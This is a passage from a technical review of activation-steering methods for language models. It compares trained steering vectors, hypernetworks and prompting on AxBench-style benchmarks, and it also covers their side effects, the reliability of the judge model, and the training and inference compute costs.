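The arithmetic prompts contain five worked examples and are about 1,000 tokens long, compared with about 17 for a typical training instruction. Bao and colleagues used the same answers to test whether steering still works in a longer context. The table gives AxBench-style steering scores, with the concept rating in brackets.

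| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.03 (1.12) | 1.33 (1.33) | 1.47 (1.55) |
| Full-sequence, SimPO | 0.70 (1.42) | 0.75 (1.35) | 0.90 (1.28) |
| PrOSV, SimPO | 0.39 (0.36) | 0.58 (0.61) | 1.08 (1.02) |

Prompting does far better than steering on all three models. On the Gemma models, PrOSV mostly fails to get the concept into the answers, which is not surprising when the model attends to a thousand other tokens besides the four altered ones. Full-sequence steering often succeeds, but its answers are less relevant. On Qwen, PrOSV does better than full-sequence steering, mainly because its answers are more relevant, with a rating of 1.92 compared with 1.12.

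Length may not be the only difficulty, because the five examples all show plain solutions without the concept, and a model tends to copy the pattern of its examples. A long document followed by an ordinary question would better isolate the effect of length. A thousand tokens is also short for current uses, so it is unclear whether PrOSV would work in a long conversation, where the steered tokens at the end of the first prompt would soon be far from the text being generated.

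### Requests that forbid the concept

The earlier results on Gemma-2-9B showed that full-sequence vectors work far better than prompting when a request tells the model to avoid the concept. Bao and colleagues ran the same test on PrOSV, using ordinary requests that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to rule out the concept. One request asked for places to visit in the United States in November, without any reference to night-time. The next table lists scores on these requests alongside arithmetic accuracy. All vectors use the preference loss, and two rows show the full-sequence vectors at reduced strength.

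| Method | 9B, arithmetic (%) | 9B, concept forbidden | 32B, arithmetic (%) | 32B, concept forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 88.6 | 0.080 | 93.4 | 0.125 |
| Full-sequence, full strength | 4.2 | 0.847 | 6.9 | 0.925 |
| Full-sequence, 80% | 20.8 | 0.512 | 25.9 | 0.716 |
| Full-sequence, 50% | 59.1 | 0.171 | 77.6 | 0.141 |
| PrOSV | 66.8 | 0.601 | 79.2 | 0.775 |

PrOSV is less resistant than full-sequence steering at full strength but much more resistant than prompting. On the 2B model, it scored 0.457 when the request ruled out the concept, compared with 0.102 for prompting. PrOSV also outperforms full-sequence steering at 80% strength in both columns for both models, so its advantage does not come merely from steering more weakly.

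The results are less favourable to PrOSV at half strength. Full-sequence vectors trained by language modelling then kept 75.2% of arithmetic answers correct on the 9B model and 82.0% on Qwen, compared with 68.4% and 78.2% for PrOSV. The full-sequence vectors lost nearly all their resistance to contrary requests, but many uses of steering don't need it. Bao and colleagues don't report how well the half-strength vectors insert a concept into ordinary answers, so it is hard to know whether PrOSV preserves abilities better at equal steering quality. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* doesn't test PrOSV, which leaves no outside check on this point.

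### Brief steering with untrained vectors

Zhu and Zhu provide separate evidence that steering can stop early. Their method, Prefix Steering, uses existing mean-difference directions, starts at the last prompt token and ends after one or five tokens. They tested it on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models towards refusal of harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem.

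Steering one or five tokens often kept most of the effect of steering every token, with smaller losses on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or on the mathematics problems themselves. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token of a request for drug synthesis instructions, and OLMo began its answer with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal depends mostly on an answer's first few words. The format results are more surprising, since the model has to work through the whole problem before the format matters. Zhu and Zhu don't determine whether the effect lasts because of the altered cache or because of the text the model has already written.

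In their comparison, prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, while steering was better for refusal and for leaving the box out. They suggest that these models tend to box their answers, so an instruction to do so reinforces that tendency and an instruction not to has to overcome it. AxBench requires the model to keep returning to an unrelated topic, but none of these five targets does. For such topics, the evidence for brief steering still comes from trained vectors.

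## Tests by other groups in 2026 and the limits of the benchmark

Most of the scores so far come from the teams that developed the methods, and each team used its own training settings and tuning. In October 2026, researchers at Peking University and other institutions published *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which compares 23 methods under one protocol. Their test suite, SteerScope, also measures how steering affects abilities that AxBench doesn't test.

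The SteerScope team used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and applied every single-layer method at layer 20. They kept AxBench's 500 concepts, 128-token limit and judge, GPT-4o-mini, but used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write the training responses. For each method with a steering factor, they also used one value for all concepts instead of one per concept. They chose that value using the test answers, which slightly favours these methods over those without a factor.

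The trained methods include RePS, HyperSteer, FLAS and both PSR models, but not BiPO or PrOSV. For comparison, the team ran LoRA, full finetuning (on only 20 concepts, to save compute) and two kinds of prompting. For the first kind, DeepSeek wrote a separate prompt for each concept. The second, the "simple prompt", was a fixed instruction to include the named concept even where it made no sense.

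### Steering scores under one protocol

The table shows how much each method raised the steering score and lowered the relevance rating, compared with the unsteered model. All figures are for English requests. They cover 50 concepts about ordinary text, except those for full finetuning, which cover 13 concepts on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B.

| Method | 2B, steering score | 2B, relevance | 9B, steering score | 9B, relevance |
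|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, all layers | +0.947 | −0.484 | +1.180 | −0.198 |
| Prompt written for the concept | +0.844 | −0.111 | +1.028 | −0.038 |
| Simple prompt | +0.601 | −0.304 | +0.985 | −0.514 |
| PSR, one layer | +0.321 | −0.592 | +0.935 | −0.326 |
| LoReFT | +0.877 | −0.420 | +0.917 | −0.389 |
| HyperSteer | +0.584 | −0.343 | +0.913 | −0.442 |
| RePS | +0.633 | −0.479 | +0.879 | −0.663 |
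| FLAS | +0.615 | −0.671 | +0.854 | −0.412 |
| LoRA | +0.798 | −0.304 | +0.690 | −0.187 |
| Full finetuning | +0.725 | −0.685 | +0.592 | −0.527 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.449 | −0.319 | +0.576 | −0.910 |
| Mean difference | +0.219 | −0.265 | +0.346 | −0.379 |
| Language-modelling vector | +0.359 | −0.541 | +0.057 | −0.698 |

Only all-layer PSR clearly beats the concept-specific prompt, by 0.102 on the 2B model and 0.152 on the 9B. LoReFT's lead of 0.033 on the 2B model is within the noise for 50 concepts. The linear probe and two versions of ODESteer, a classifier-based method, gained at most 0.212.

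These gains also show what share of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting each method closes. The next table compares these shares with those in the original papers, for concepts the methods were trained on.

| Share of the gap closed | 2B, original | 2B, SteerScope | 9B, original | 9B, SteerScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 232% | 42% | 125% | 62% |
| HyperSteer | 105% | 34% | 104% | 74% |
| PSR, all layers | 163% | 126% | 110% | 134% |
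| RePS | 44% | 47% | 59% | 67% |
| LoReFT | 96% | 108% | 33% | 75% |

FLAS and HyperSteer matched or beat prompting in their developers' tests but fall well below it here, probably because the SteerScope team trained them on 500 concepts instead of about 16,000. Jin and colleagues had found that 500 concepts were too few for FLAS to overtake prompting on the 2B model. HyperSteer's network also had only four layers, compared with 22 or 34 in the best original version. SteerScope therefore measures how these methods perform after training on a few hundred concepts. It doesn't test them on new descriptions, which they were designed to handle.

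The RePS and all-layer PSR results hold up much better. RePS closes slightly more of the gap than in its original test, even with different training data and a single factor for all concepts. Single-layer PSR is again weak on the 2B model and strong on the 9B, as Heyman and Vandeputte found with the matching loss.

SteerScope doesn't settle whether the preference loss helps, though. RePS scored far higher than the language-modelling vector, but the team trained that vector for three passes through the data and RePS for 18. They also trained the vector on both ordinary responses and responses containing the concept. LoReFT, which they trained only on responses containing the concept, scored higher than RePS on both models. On the 9B model, that reverses the order that Wu and colleagues found, although the difference is small.

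### Side effects

The team tracked eleven possible side effects. Two are the relevance and fluency ratings, and the others come from standard tests:

- knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and language understanding (SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks)
- the easiest problems from MATH, a mathematics test, and the format rules of IFEval
- two measures of social bias from a question set called BBQ
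- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, from JailbreakBench

They expressed each loss as a fraction of the measure's full range and averaged the eleven losses. Over all 500 concepts, all-layer PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the 2B model, with an average loss of 0.11, and by 1.30 on the 9B model, with an average loss of 0.12. No activation method got a higher concept rating than the concept-specific prompt without a larger average loss. The team concludes that activation steering does not yet beat prompting when side effects are taken into account.

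Weighting the measures equally has little effect on the result. The team drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat the prompt on both the concept rating and the average loss. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, this was still true of 89% of the sets on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B.

However, the result means only that no method both adds more of the concept than prompting and does less damage. All-layer PSR adds more of the concept than prompting but also does more damage, so the choice between them depends on how much the user wants the concept.

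The average can also hide a severe loss in one ability. Full-sequence steering lowered Qwen2.5-32B's arithmetic accuracy by about 90 points in the tests by Bao and colleagues, but a loss of that size on one of eleven measures would add only 0.08 to the average. Five of the eleven measures come from multiple-choice tests, so SteerScope probably understates the harm to longer written work.

Steering does not always lower these scores. Some weak interventions raised MMLU accuracy on the 2B model, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when the team reversed the steering direction. The team suggests that the concept itself interacts with the ability being tested, since a random disturbance would have had similar effects in both directions.

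### Fewer examples and other languages

All-layer PSR fell behind prompting when it had 24 training examples per concept instead of 144. It raised the steering score by 0.628 on the 2B model and 0.914 on the 9B, while prompting raised it by 0.785 and 1.062. On the 9B model, HyperSteer gained 0.714, RePS 0.583 and FLAS 0.171. The team kept the steering factors from the full-data runs, so some of these interventions may have been too weak.

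The team also tried requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its English gain on the 2B model and 95% on the 9B, and all-layer PSR kept 92% and 96%. RePS kept only 57% and 76%, and FLAS 43% and 70%. With RePS, the concept appeared about as often as in English, but the answers were less relevant to the request. On the 2B model, RePS's relevance loss grew from 0.479 in English to 0.820 in the other languages.

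### Requiring a minimum quality

An AxBench answer can score fairly well with mediocre fluency and relevance if the concept rating is high. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how much this affects the ranking of methods. Their own method, CCS, computes a steering vector without gradient training. It starts from the difference between a concept's average activation and the average over all concepts, then removes directions along which the other concepts vary more than the target does.

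They compared CCS with six other methods that need no gradient training, using 50 AxBench concepts and three models with eight or nine billion parameters. They required minimum average ratings for fluency and instruction following, and kept only the concepts on which every method could meet them. The table gives the increase in steering score over the unsteered models. Those models scored about 0.16, perhaps because some concepts, such as punctuation marks, appear in any answer.

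| Minimum rating | None | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | +404% | +368% | +303% | +193% | +184% | +91% |
| Best other method | +198% | +182% | +162% | +128% | +138% | +87% |
| Concepts left | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 32 | 11 |

CCS stays first throughout, but its lead shrinks from 186 percentage points at a minimum of 1.0 to 46 at 1.5. Part of this drop comes from changes in the set of concepts, but the lead also falls from 206 points with no minimum to 141 at 1.2, a range in which all 50 concepts remain. The methods that steer hardest lose the most because more of their score comes from lower-quality answers. At 1.7, no concept passes for every method.

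The test includes neither prompting nor vectors like RePS. A minimum for relevance would probably hurt RePS much more than prompting, since RePS lost 0.663 in relevance on the 9B model in SteerScope and prompting lost 0.038. A minimum for fluency could hurt both. Prompted answers from that model average only a little above 1 for fluency, so a minimum of 1.2 might exclude prompting on many concepts.

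### Simpler methods that come close

Other results from 2026 raise the question of whether good steering needs a special training objective. The November paper *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, whose rank-8 LoRA scored 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, also tested a "shift adapter", which is one constant vector per layer, trained on sample answers and added at every token. The shift adapter scored 0.867 over the same 500 concepts. The difference of 0.047 is small but probably real, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.072.

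The shift and LoRA included the concept almost equally well, with ratings of 0.97 and 0.98. LoRA's advantage was mostly in relevance, where it scored 1.58 and the shift scored 1.49. The researchers chose the learning rate for each concept from results on the other 499, so neither method had a strength tuned for each concept. The best mean-difference vector in the same test scored 0.207.

This comparison did not include prompting, and the answers were only 64 tokens long, so the scores don't show how much of the gap to prompting was closed. They are consistent with the 0.792 that Heyman and Vandeputte reported for constant vectors trained by language modelling and added at all layers of the same model. On a 2B model, adding vectors at every layer seems to work at least as well as using a preference loss at one layer. The 9B model is a harder case because such vectors came close to prompting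 there only when trained with the matching loss.

Selecting suitable features can achieve some of the gains of training, as Jørgensen and Hansen showed with SAE features they relabelled using Stack Exchange tags. For these features, the gap in concept rating between steering and prompting mostly closed, so the remaining deficit must be in relevance and fluency. Performance fell only modestly when they left out their filter for features with a strong effect on the output.

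But on the 9B model, the LoRA baseline that these features roughly match scores far below prompting. The result therefore weakens the case for using special objectives to match LoRA, but not for using them to match prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and expect prompting to remain better for practical use.

CCS is stronger evidence. On Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for a mean difference and 1.03 for prompting, so it closed 65% of the gap between those two methods without gradient training. The score is somewhat inflated because Xenos and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on the test answers. Their mean-difference baseline also scored higher than AxBench's 0.322, so the 0.84 isn't directly comparable with the 0.892 for RePS. Still, training may improve on a mean difference partly just by removing irrelevant topic and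 style.

### Whether the judge can be trusted

GPT-4o-mini both wrote AxBench's training answers and judged the results, so trained methods may score higher partly because they copy its style, which a prompted Gemma does not do. SteerScope partly tests this by using training answers from DeepSeek while keeping GPT-4o-mini as the judge. RePS closed about as much of the gap as before, and all-layer PSR still beat prompting. Copying the judge's style is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gains, although the SteerScope team also changed other things.

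The judge's ratings agree moderately with human ratings, about as well as people's ratings agree with each other. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* recounts that in AxBench's own check, five people each rated 30 steered answers. The correlation was 0.57 between pairs of people and 0.58 between people and the judge. That is enough to rely on the judge for averages over thousands of answers, but not for single answers.

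Xenos and colleagues ran a larger check, comparing ratings from 23 people with those from Qwen2.5-32B on 296 answers. The people and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order. For individual answers, their ratings had a correlation of 0.55 for both concept and relevance, but 0.19 for fluency. People gave 77% of the answers the top fluency rating, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. If AxBench's judge, GPT-4o-mini, is similarly strict, the low fluency ratings that keep most AxBench scores below 1.5 may reflect its strictness more than bad English.

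Cut-off answers may be one reason for the low ratings. AxBench's instructions tell the judge to disregard completeness, but they don't explain that a token limit cuts answers short. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) rewrites the rubric to explain the limit and to tell the judge not to lower the fluency rating when an answer stops mid-sentence.

The judge also makes obvious mistakes. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a model steered toward ornithology is asked for the history of Walt Disney. It describes Disney as a rather plain bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gives it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some aspects more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured a particular steering method.

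### Answer length

Wu and colleagues' evidence that judges favour longer answers is indirect, because longer answers also have more room to express the concept. Either way, scores from tests with different length limits, such as those for FLAS and prompting, are hard to compare.

The 128-token limit probably also lowers prompting's scores more than steering's. The limit allows fewer than 100 words, and a prompted model may answer the question before bringing in the concept, while a vector applied at every token pushes towards the concept from the first word. Prompted models did get higher concept ratings in the longer arithmetic answers that Bao and colleagues collected, though the requests were different. A better test would compare prompting and steering on the same requests at several length limits.

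### Tuned vectors and untuned prompts

AxBench picks the best of 14 factors for each concept and vector but uses each prompt as written. Choosing the factor per concept seems to matter less for RePS than one might expect, since RePS did well in SteerScope with one factor for all concepts. Choosing two other settings separately for each concept raised the AxBench score of CCS by 0.14 to 0.19.

The wording of a prompt also changes how strongly it steers. On the 9B model in SteerScope, the simple prompt raised the concept rating by 1.453, compared with 1.084 for the concept-specific prompt and 1.410 for all-layer PSR. It also made the answers much less relevant, as a larger steering factor does. So, at least on this model, a simple prompt can also produce the high concept ratings that SteerScope presents as an advantage of adjustable steering.

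A fairer comparison would test several prompts per concept on a few requests and keep the best, as AxBench does with steering factors. On the 2B model, the concept-specific prompt beat the simple one by 0.243, so a prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice between two trained methods.

### Concepts that do not fit the question

Most AxBench concepts have nothing to do with the request. The template for writing training answers calls for a response related to the concept even if its overall meaning is "not fully coherent", and the relevance rating depends only on the topic. A high steering score therefore means a method can work an unrelated topic into an answer that stays roughly on subject, which few people want from a model. Xenos and colleagues had to explain to their human raters that the concept might be out of place on purpose, because raters otherwise marked such answers down.

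Some concepts are odd. About a fifth concern programming and the web. Others are punctuation marks or common words, which Xenos and colleagues left out of the human study because text successfully steered towards them looks the same as broken text.

On all three models, CCS trailed prompting on AxBench but beat it on personality traits, emotions and truthfulness. On Gemma-2-9B, CCS scored 82.4 out of 100 for personality, compared with 70.4 for prompting, and 89.4 for emotions, compared with 76.7. However, the comparison favours CCS because its settings were tuned for each target, while the prompt was a single fixed sentence.

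AxBench also tests only one reply per conversation. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, on five AxBench concepts, and counted the replies that were fluent and contained the concept. That share fell from 91% at the start to 71% at the end with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with CCS. The prompted replies stayed fluent but dropped the concept more often, while the steered replies kept the concept but became less fluent. The judge did not rate relevance after the first turn, so steered replies that ignored the user's question could still count as successes.

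## What training costs, per concept and in advance

AxBench scores a method that needs one sentence of text on the same terms as one that needs a million training examples. Some work has to be repeated for every concept, namely writing examples, training and choosing a strength. Other work, such as tuning the training settings or training a hypernetwork, happens only once per model. Each method also adds some computation to every request.

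### Vectors trained one concept at a time

RePS needs 72 preference pairs per concept, and GPT-4o-mini writes the responses that contain the concept. Wu and colleagues report 5 to 8 minutes of training per concept, or 42 to 67 hours for 500 concepts on one GPU. Each concept can be trained separately, so eight GPUs would finish in 5 to 8 hours.

Much of this time comes from the preference loss. For each pair, RePS needs four probability calculations, covering both responses with the vector added and both with its direction removed. Language modelling needs only one per example. The best settings on the 2B model also used 18 passes through the data for RePS and 6 for language modelling, so RePS needed 5,184 calculations per concept, twelve times the 432 for language modelling. On the 9B model, where language modelling used 12 passes, the ratio is six. Bao and colleagues measured a similar difference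 on Gemma-2-2B, where a vector took about 1.5 minutes to train with language modelling and up to 8 minutes with the positive half of the RePS loss.

Someone then has to choose the steering strength for each concept. Wu and colleagues could generate the 140 trial answers for a concept (14 strength factors on 10 instructions) in under 5 minutes at AxBench's limit of 128 tokens, and in 5 to 10 minutes at 768 tokens. For 500 concepts, that is 70,000 answers, each with three ratings from a judge model. A user who only wants a working vector could generate half as many, because AxBench reserves five of the ten instructions for testing. One factor for all concepts may also be enough, since RePS still performed well with that restriction in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*.

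Tuning takes a long time even though it uses only three development concepts. Wu and colleagues made 72 or 168 runs for each combination of intervention and loss. If every run trained vectors for all three concepts at 5 to 8 minutes per concept, 168 runs would take 42 to 67 hours, as long as training the vectors for 500 concepts. All of the roughly 1,000 runs would take 250 to 400 hours. These figures are rough because runs with fewer passes through the data finish sooner. Most of the 168 runs were for choosing the layer, since 24 combinations of the other settings were tried at each of seven layers.

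Later users can copy the published settings if they steer the same model at the same layer. With a new model, they would have to search again or accept settings that may not suit it.

PrOSV learns the steering factor during training, so a new concept needs no trial answers or judge, but there is a fifth training setting to tune in advance. Bao and colleagues calculate that, with up to four values per setting, this adds as many as 4⁵ − 4⁴ = 768 runs to the search. They divide this by the 14 factors that RePS tries per concept and conclude that learning the factor saves work overall after about 55 vectors.

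That estimate is probably too low because it assumes a tuning run takes as long as a factor trial. A tuning run includes training a vector, whereas a factor trial only involves generating ten answers with an existing vector. At 1.5 minutes each, 768 training runs take about 19 hours. If trying all 14 factors takes 5 minutes per concept, learning the factor saves time overall after about 230 concepts. With a preference loss, at 8 minutes per run, it takes about 1,230 concepts. These figures are rough because the times come from two teams with different GPUs. A smaller search would reduce the number of concepts needed.

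PSR uses the same 72 examples per concept on AxBench, but more for personality traits. For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combine 20 questions with five instructions that bring out the trait, then sample ten answers to each combination, for 1,000 in total. The procedure they follow also generates 1,000 answers showing the opposite behaviour, though they found that the answers showing the trait were enough. Having a judge rate all the answers adds to the work. For format rules, they kept at least 20 examples per rule, even if that meant including some less coherent answers.

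The matching loss also requires an extra pass through the original model, with the steering instruction, to get the activations that PSR should imitate. Heyman and Vandeputte then generate further answers for each trait to find the steering strength that gives a particular level of coherence.

PSR can't be cheaper to set up than prompting, because it starts from a prompt that already works. The same is nearly true of the other trained methods, whose examples come from prompting a language model to write about the concept. Using fewer examples would save money, but in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, all-layer PSR lost its lead over prompting when it had 24 examples per concept.

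### Where HyperSteer breaks even

HyperSteer replaces separate training runs with one large run. Sun and colleagues measured how much computation this saves on Gemma-2-2B. They first trained ReFT-r1 vectors for ten concepts and recorded the average loss on test examples. Then they trained HyperSteer on sets of 10 to 16,000 concepts that included those ten, and stopped each run when its loss on them reached the same level. Dividing a run's total computation by its number of concepts c gives a cost per concept, which closely follows the curve

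87.7 + 1521.1 · exp(−0.0034c) TFLOPs

A TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. One ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 TFLOPs however many others there are. Setting the two costs equal gives

exp(−0.0034c) = (666.3 − 87.7) / 1521.1 = 0.380

and so c = 0.967 / 0.0034, or about 284 concepts. The ReFT-r1 figure has an uncertainty of about 21 TFLOPs, which moves the break-even point to between 274 and 295. The table follows from the curve.

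| Concepts | HyperSteer, TFLOPs per concept | HyperSteer, total TFLOPs | ReFT-r1, total TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,558 | 16,000 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 1,170 | 117,000 | 67,000 |
| 284 | 667 | 189,000 | 189,000 |
| 500 | 366 | 183,000 | 333,000 |
| 1,000 | 138 | 138,000 | 666,000 |
| 16,000 | 88 | 1,403,000 | 10,660,000 |

HyperSteer needs about 55% as much computation as training separate vectors for 500 concepts, and about 13% as much for 16,000. Oddly, training it on 1,000 concepts takes less total computation than training it on 284. The drop could be real, since more varied examples might help the network learn the relation between descriptions and vectors sooner. It could also come from fitting a smooth curve to a limited number of runs, in which case the break-even point is less certain than the range of 274 to 295 suggests.

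The curve shows only how much training HyperSteer needs to match ReFT-r1's loss, not how much it needs to reach its much higher published scores. The final version went through about 1.15 million examples three times. That is 288,000 steps for the 2B model, at 12 examples per step, and 864,000 for the 9B model, at 4 per step. Training RePS vectors for 500 concepts takes 108,000 steps of 6 pairs each, or 216 steps per concept.

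So 284 concepts is the break-even point for a modest level of quality. Reaching the published scores on new descriptions takes close to the full training run, because held-out scores were still rising at 16,000 concepts. Sun and colleagues list the training compute as a limitation. The curve also leaves out the cost of generating examples with GPT-4o-mini, which grows in proportion to the number of concepts for both methods.

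In GPU time, though, HyperSteer may break even earlier. Hundreds of short runs with small batches often leave much of a GPU idle, and each has to start up separately.

### A measured case from image models

A comparison in actual GPU-hours exists for image generators. Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, trained a hypernetwork that changes the activations of a text-to-image model to give its pictures a certain style, colour palette or setting. The hypernetwork doesn't process the description itself. It takes the output of CLIP, an existing model that represents texts and images in a shared space, and predicts a scale w and a shift b for each steered activation a:

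a → wa + b

Training the hypernetwork on 610 concepts took about 64 GPU-hours. Fitting them one by one with LinEAS, the strongest comparable method, would take about 170 GPU-hours, or 0.28 per concept, so the hypernetwork breaks even at about 230 concepts. On one of the two image models, the fastest alternative to fit was contrastive activation addition, the mean-difference method that BiPO set out to improve on. It takes 641 seconds per concept, which raises the break-even point to about 360. Both estimates assume that training takes 64 GPU-hours however many concepts there are, although a smaller set might need less. They are still close to HyperSteer's break-even point of 284, despite the different models and training methods.

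Once trained, HyperTransport produces an intervention for a new concept in 0.26 seconds on one image model and 0.08 seconds on the other, compared with 936 and 543 seconds for LinEAS. Maiorca and colleagues tested HyperTransport on 167 concepts that it had not seen in training. It brought them into the pictures about as well as LinEAS, which had trained on each one. HyperTransport scored 0.280 and LinEAS 0.278 on the first image model, and they scored 0.266 and 0.264 on the second.

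HyperSteer's performance drops more on new concepts, but the tasks are very different. A painting style applies to the whole picture and rarely conflicts with the request. CLIP also supplies a good representation of visual concepts, and the 64 hours don't include the time spent training it.

HyperTransport's network is about a thousand times smaller than the image generator it steers. HyperSteer's network is as large as the model it steers, which Maiorca and colleagues call a practical limitation. Steering language models may not require a network that large either, given how well a two-layer HyperSteer and the much smaller FLAS network performed.

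### What each request costs

Prompting needs no training, but the model has to process the extra tokens. Bao and colleagues give an example on Llama-2-7B with a 20-token request, a 100-token steering prompt and a 128-token answer. The steering prompt increases the computation before the answer starts to about six times what the request alone would need. Attending to the extra tokens then adds only 0.41% to the computation for each answer token. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the steering instruction adds only 0.77% to the initial computation.

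Running a steering vector adds almost no computation. Adding a precomputed αv at one layer increases the computation per token by about one part in three million. PrOSV reduces this added computation by a factor of 37, because it steers 4 tokens in this example instead of all 148, but the saving has no practical value when the original amount is so small. Counted the same way, all-layer PSR on Gemma-2-2B adds less than 0.01%.

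Using a vector could in principle save enough compute through shorter prompts to offset its training. A 100-token steering prompt uses about 0.33 TFLOPs per request on Gemma-2-2B, according to the formula that Bao and colleagues use. Training a ReFT-r1 vector takes 666 TFLOPs, so replacing the prompt with the vector would offset the training compute after about 2,000 requests.

But a server can process the steering prompt once and store its keys and values, which stay the same because the prompt comes before the request. Attending to them then adds only about 0.0036 TFLOPs per request, so the vector needs nearly 190,000 requests to break even. This comparison still favors the vector, because it leaves out the compute for the examples, the tuning and the choice of strength, and ignores that ReFT-r1 steers much less well than a prompt does.

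Hypernetworks need more computing resources to run than steering vectors or prompts. The best HyperSteer model for Gemma-2-2B roughly doubles the memory a server needs for weights, and the extra memory could hold more than a million steering vectors. HyperSteer also slows the processing of each request. FLAS slows the generation of every token, so a long answer takes noticeably longer with FLAS than with a prompt.

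The description-only version of HyperSteer avoids most of this. Its vector doesn't depend on the request, so an engineer can generate it once, store it and unload the hypernetwork. But it steers much worse than the version that uses the request.

### One concept, 500 concepts or any concept

The next table compares what it takes to prepare different numbers of concepts, assuming good training settings are already known. The times are for one GPU and exclude the time spent choosing a steering strength. The times for the language-modelling vector are for Gemma-2-2B.

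| Method | One concept | 500 concepts | 16,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1 prompt | 500 prompts | 16,000 prompts |
| Language-modelling vector | 72 examples, 1.5 minutes | 36,000 examples, 12.5 hours | 1.15 million examples, 400 hours |
| RePS vector | 72 pairs, 5–8 minutes | 36,000 pairs, 42–67 hours | 1.15 million pairs, 1,300–2,100 hours |

For one concept, prompting is by far the cheapest method. Among the trained methods, a language-modelling vector with a learned factor costs least, because it needs neither preference pairs nor trial answers. But if nobody has tuned the model before, searching for settings will cost far more than training the vector. Training a hypernetwork for a single concept makes no sense. A trained vector might save money only when it replaces a fixed instruction that a service would otherwise send with a very large number of short requests, and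 even then, storing the instruction's keys and values removes most of the saving.

With 500 concepts, prompting still requires only 500 short texts, which a language model can write. RePS needs 42 to 67 hours of training and up to another 42 hours to test different factors. A language-modelling vector with a learned factor takes 12.5 hours and no search, so it probably needs the least computation of the trained options at this scale. Judging from its curve, HyperSteer would use 45% less computation to train than separate ReFT-r1 vectors. But it also needs extra computation for as long as the system is in use, which would cancel out the saving in training after enough requests. A hypernetwork is therefore hard to justify for a fixed list of 500 concepts unless the list is likely to grow.

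When users can ask for any concept, a hypernetwork becomes preferable to training separately for each one. Separate training means generating 72 examples and waiting several minutes for every new concept, so the total work has no limit. A hypernetwork takes a lot of compute to train, but only once, and each new description then takes one pass through the network. FLAS suits this use better than HyperSteer, whose published scores depend on using trial answers to choose a factor for each concept.

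Prompting takes less work than both even here, since the user's description can go straight into the prompt. It is also the easiest method to move to another model, because the old prompt will often work unchanged. A vector may still work after finetuning, as Cao and colleagues found with BiPO, but a model with different internals needs new vectors or a new hypernetwork, usually after another round of tuning.
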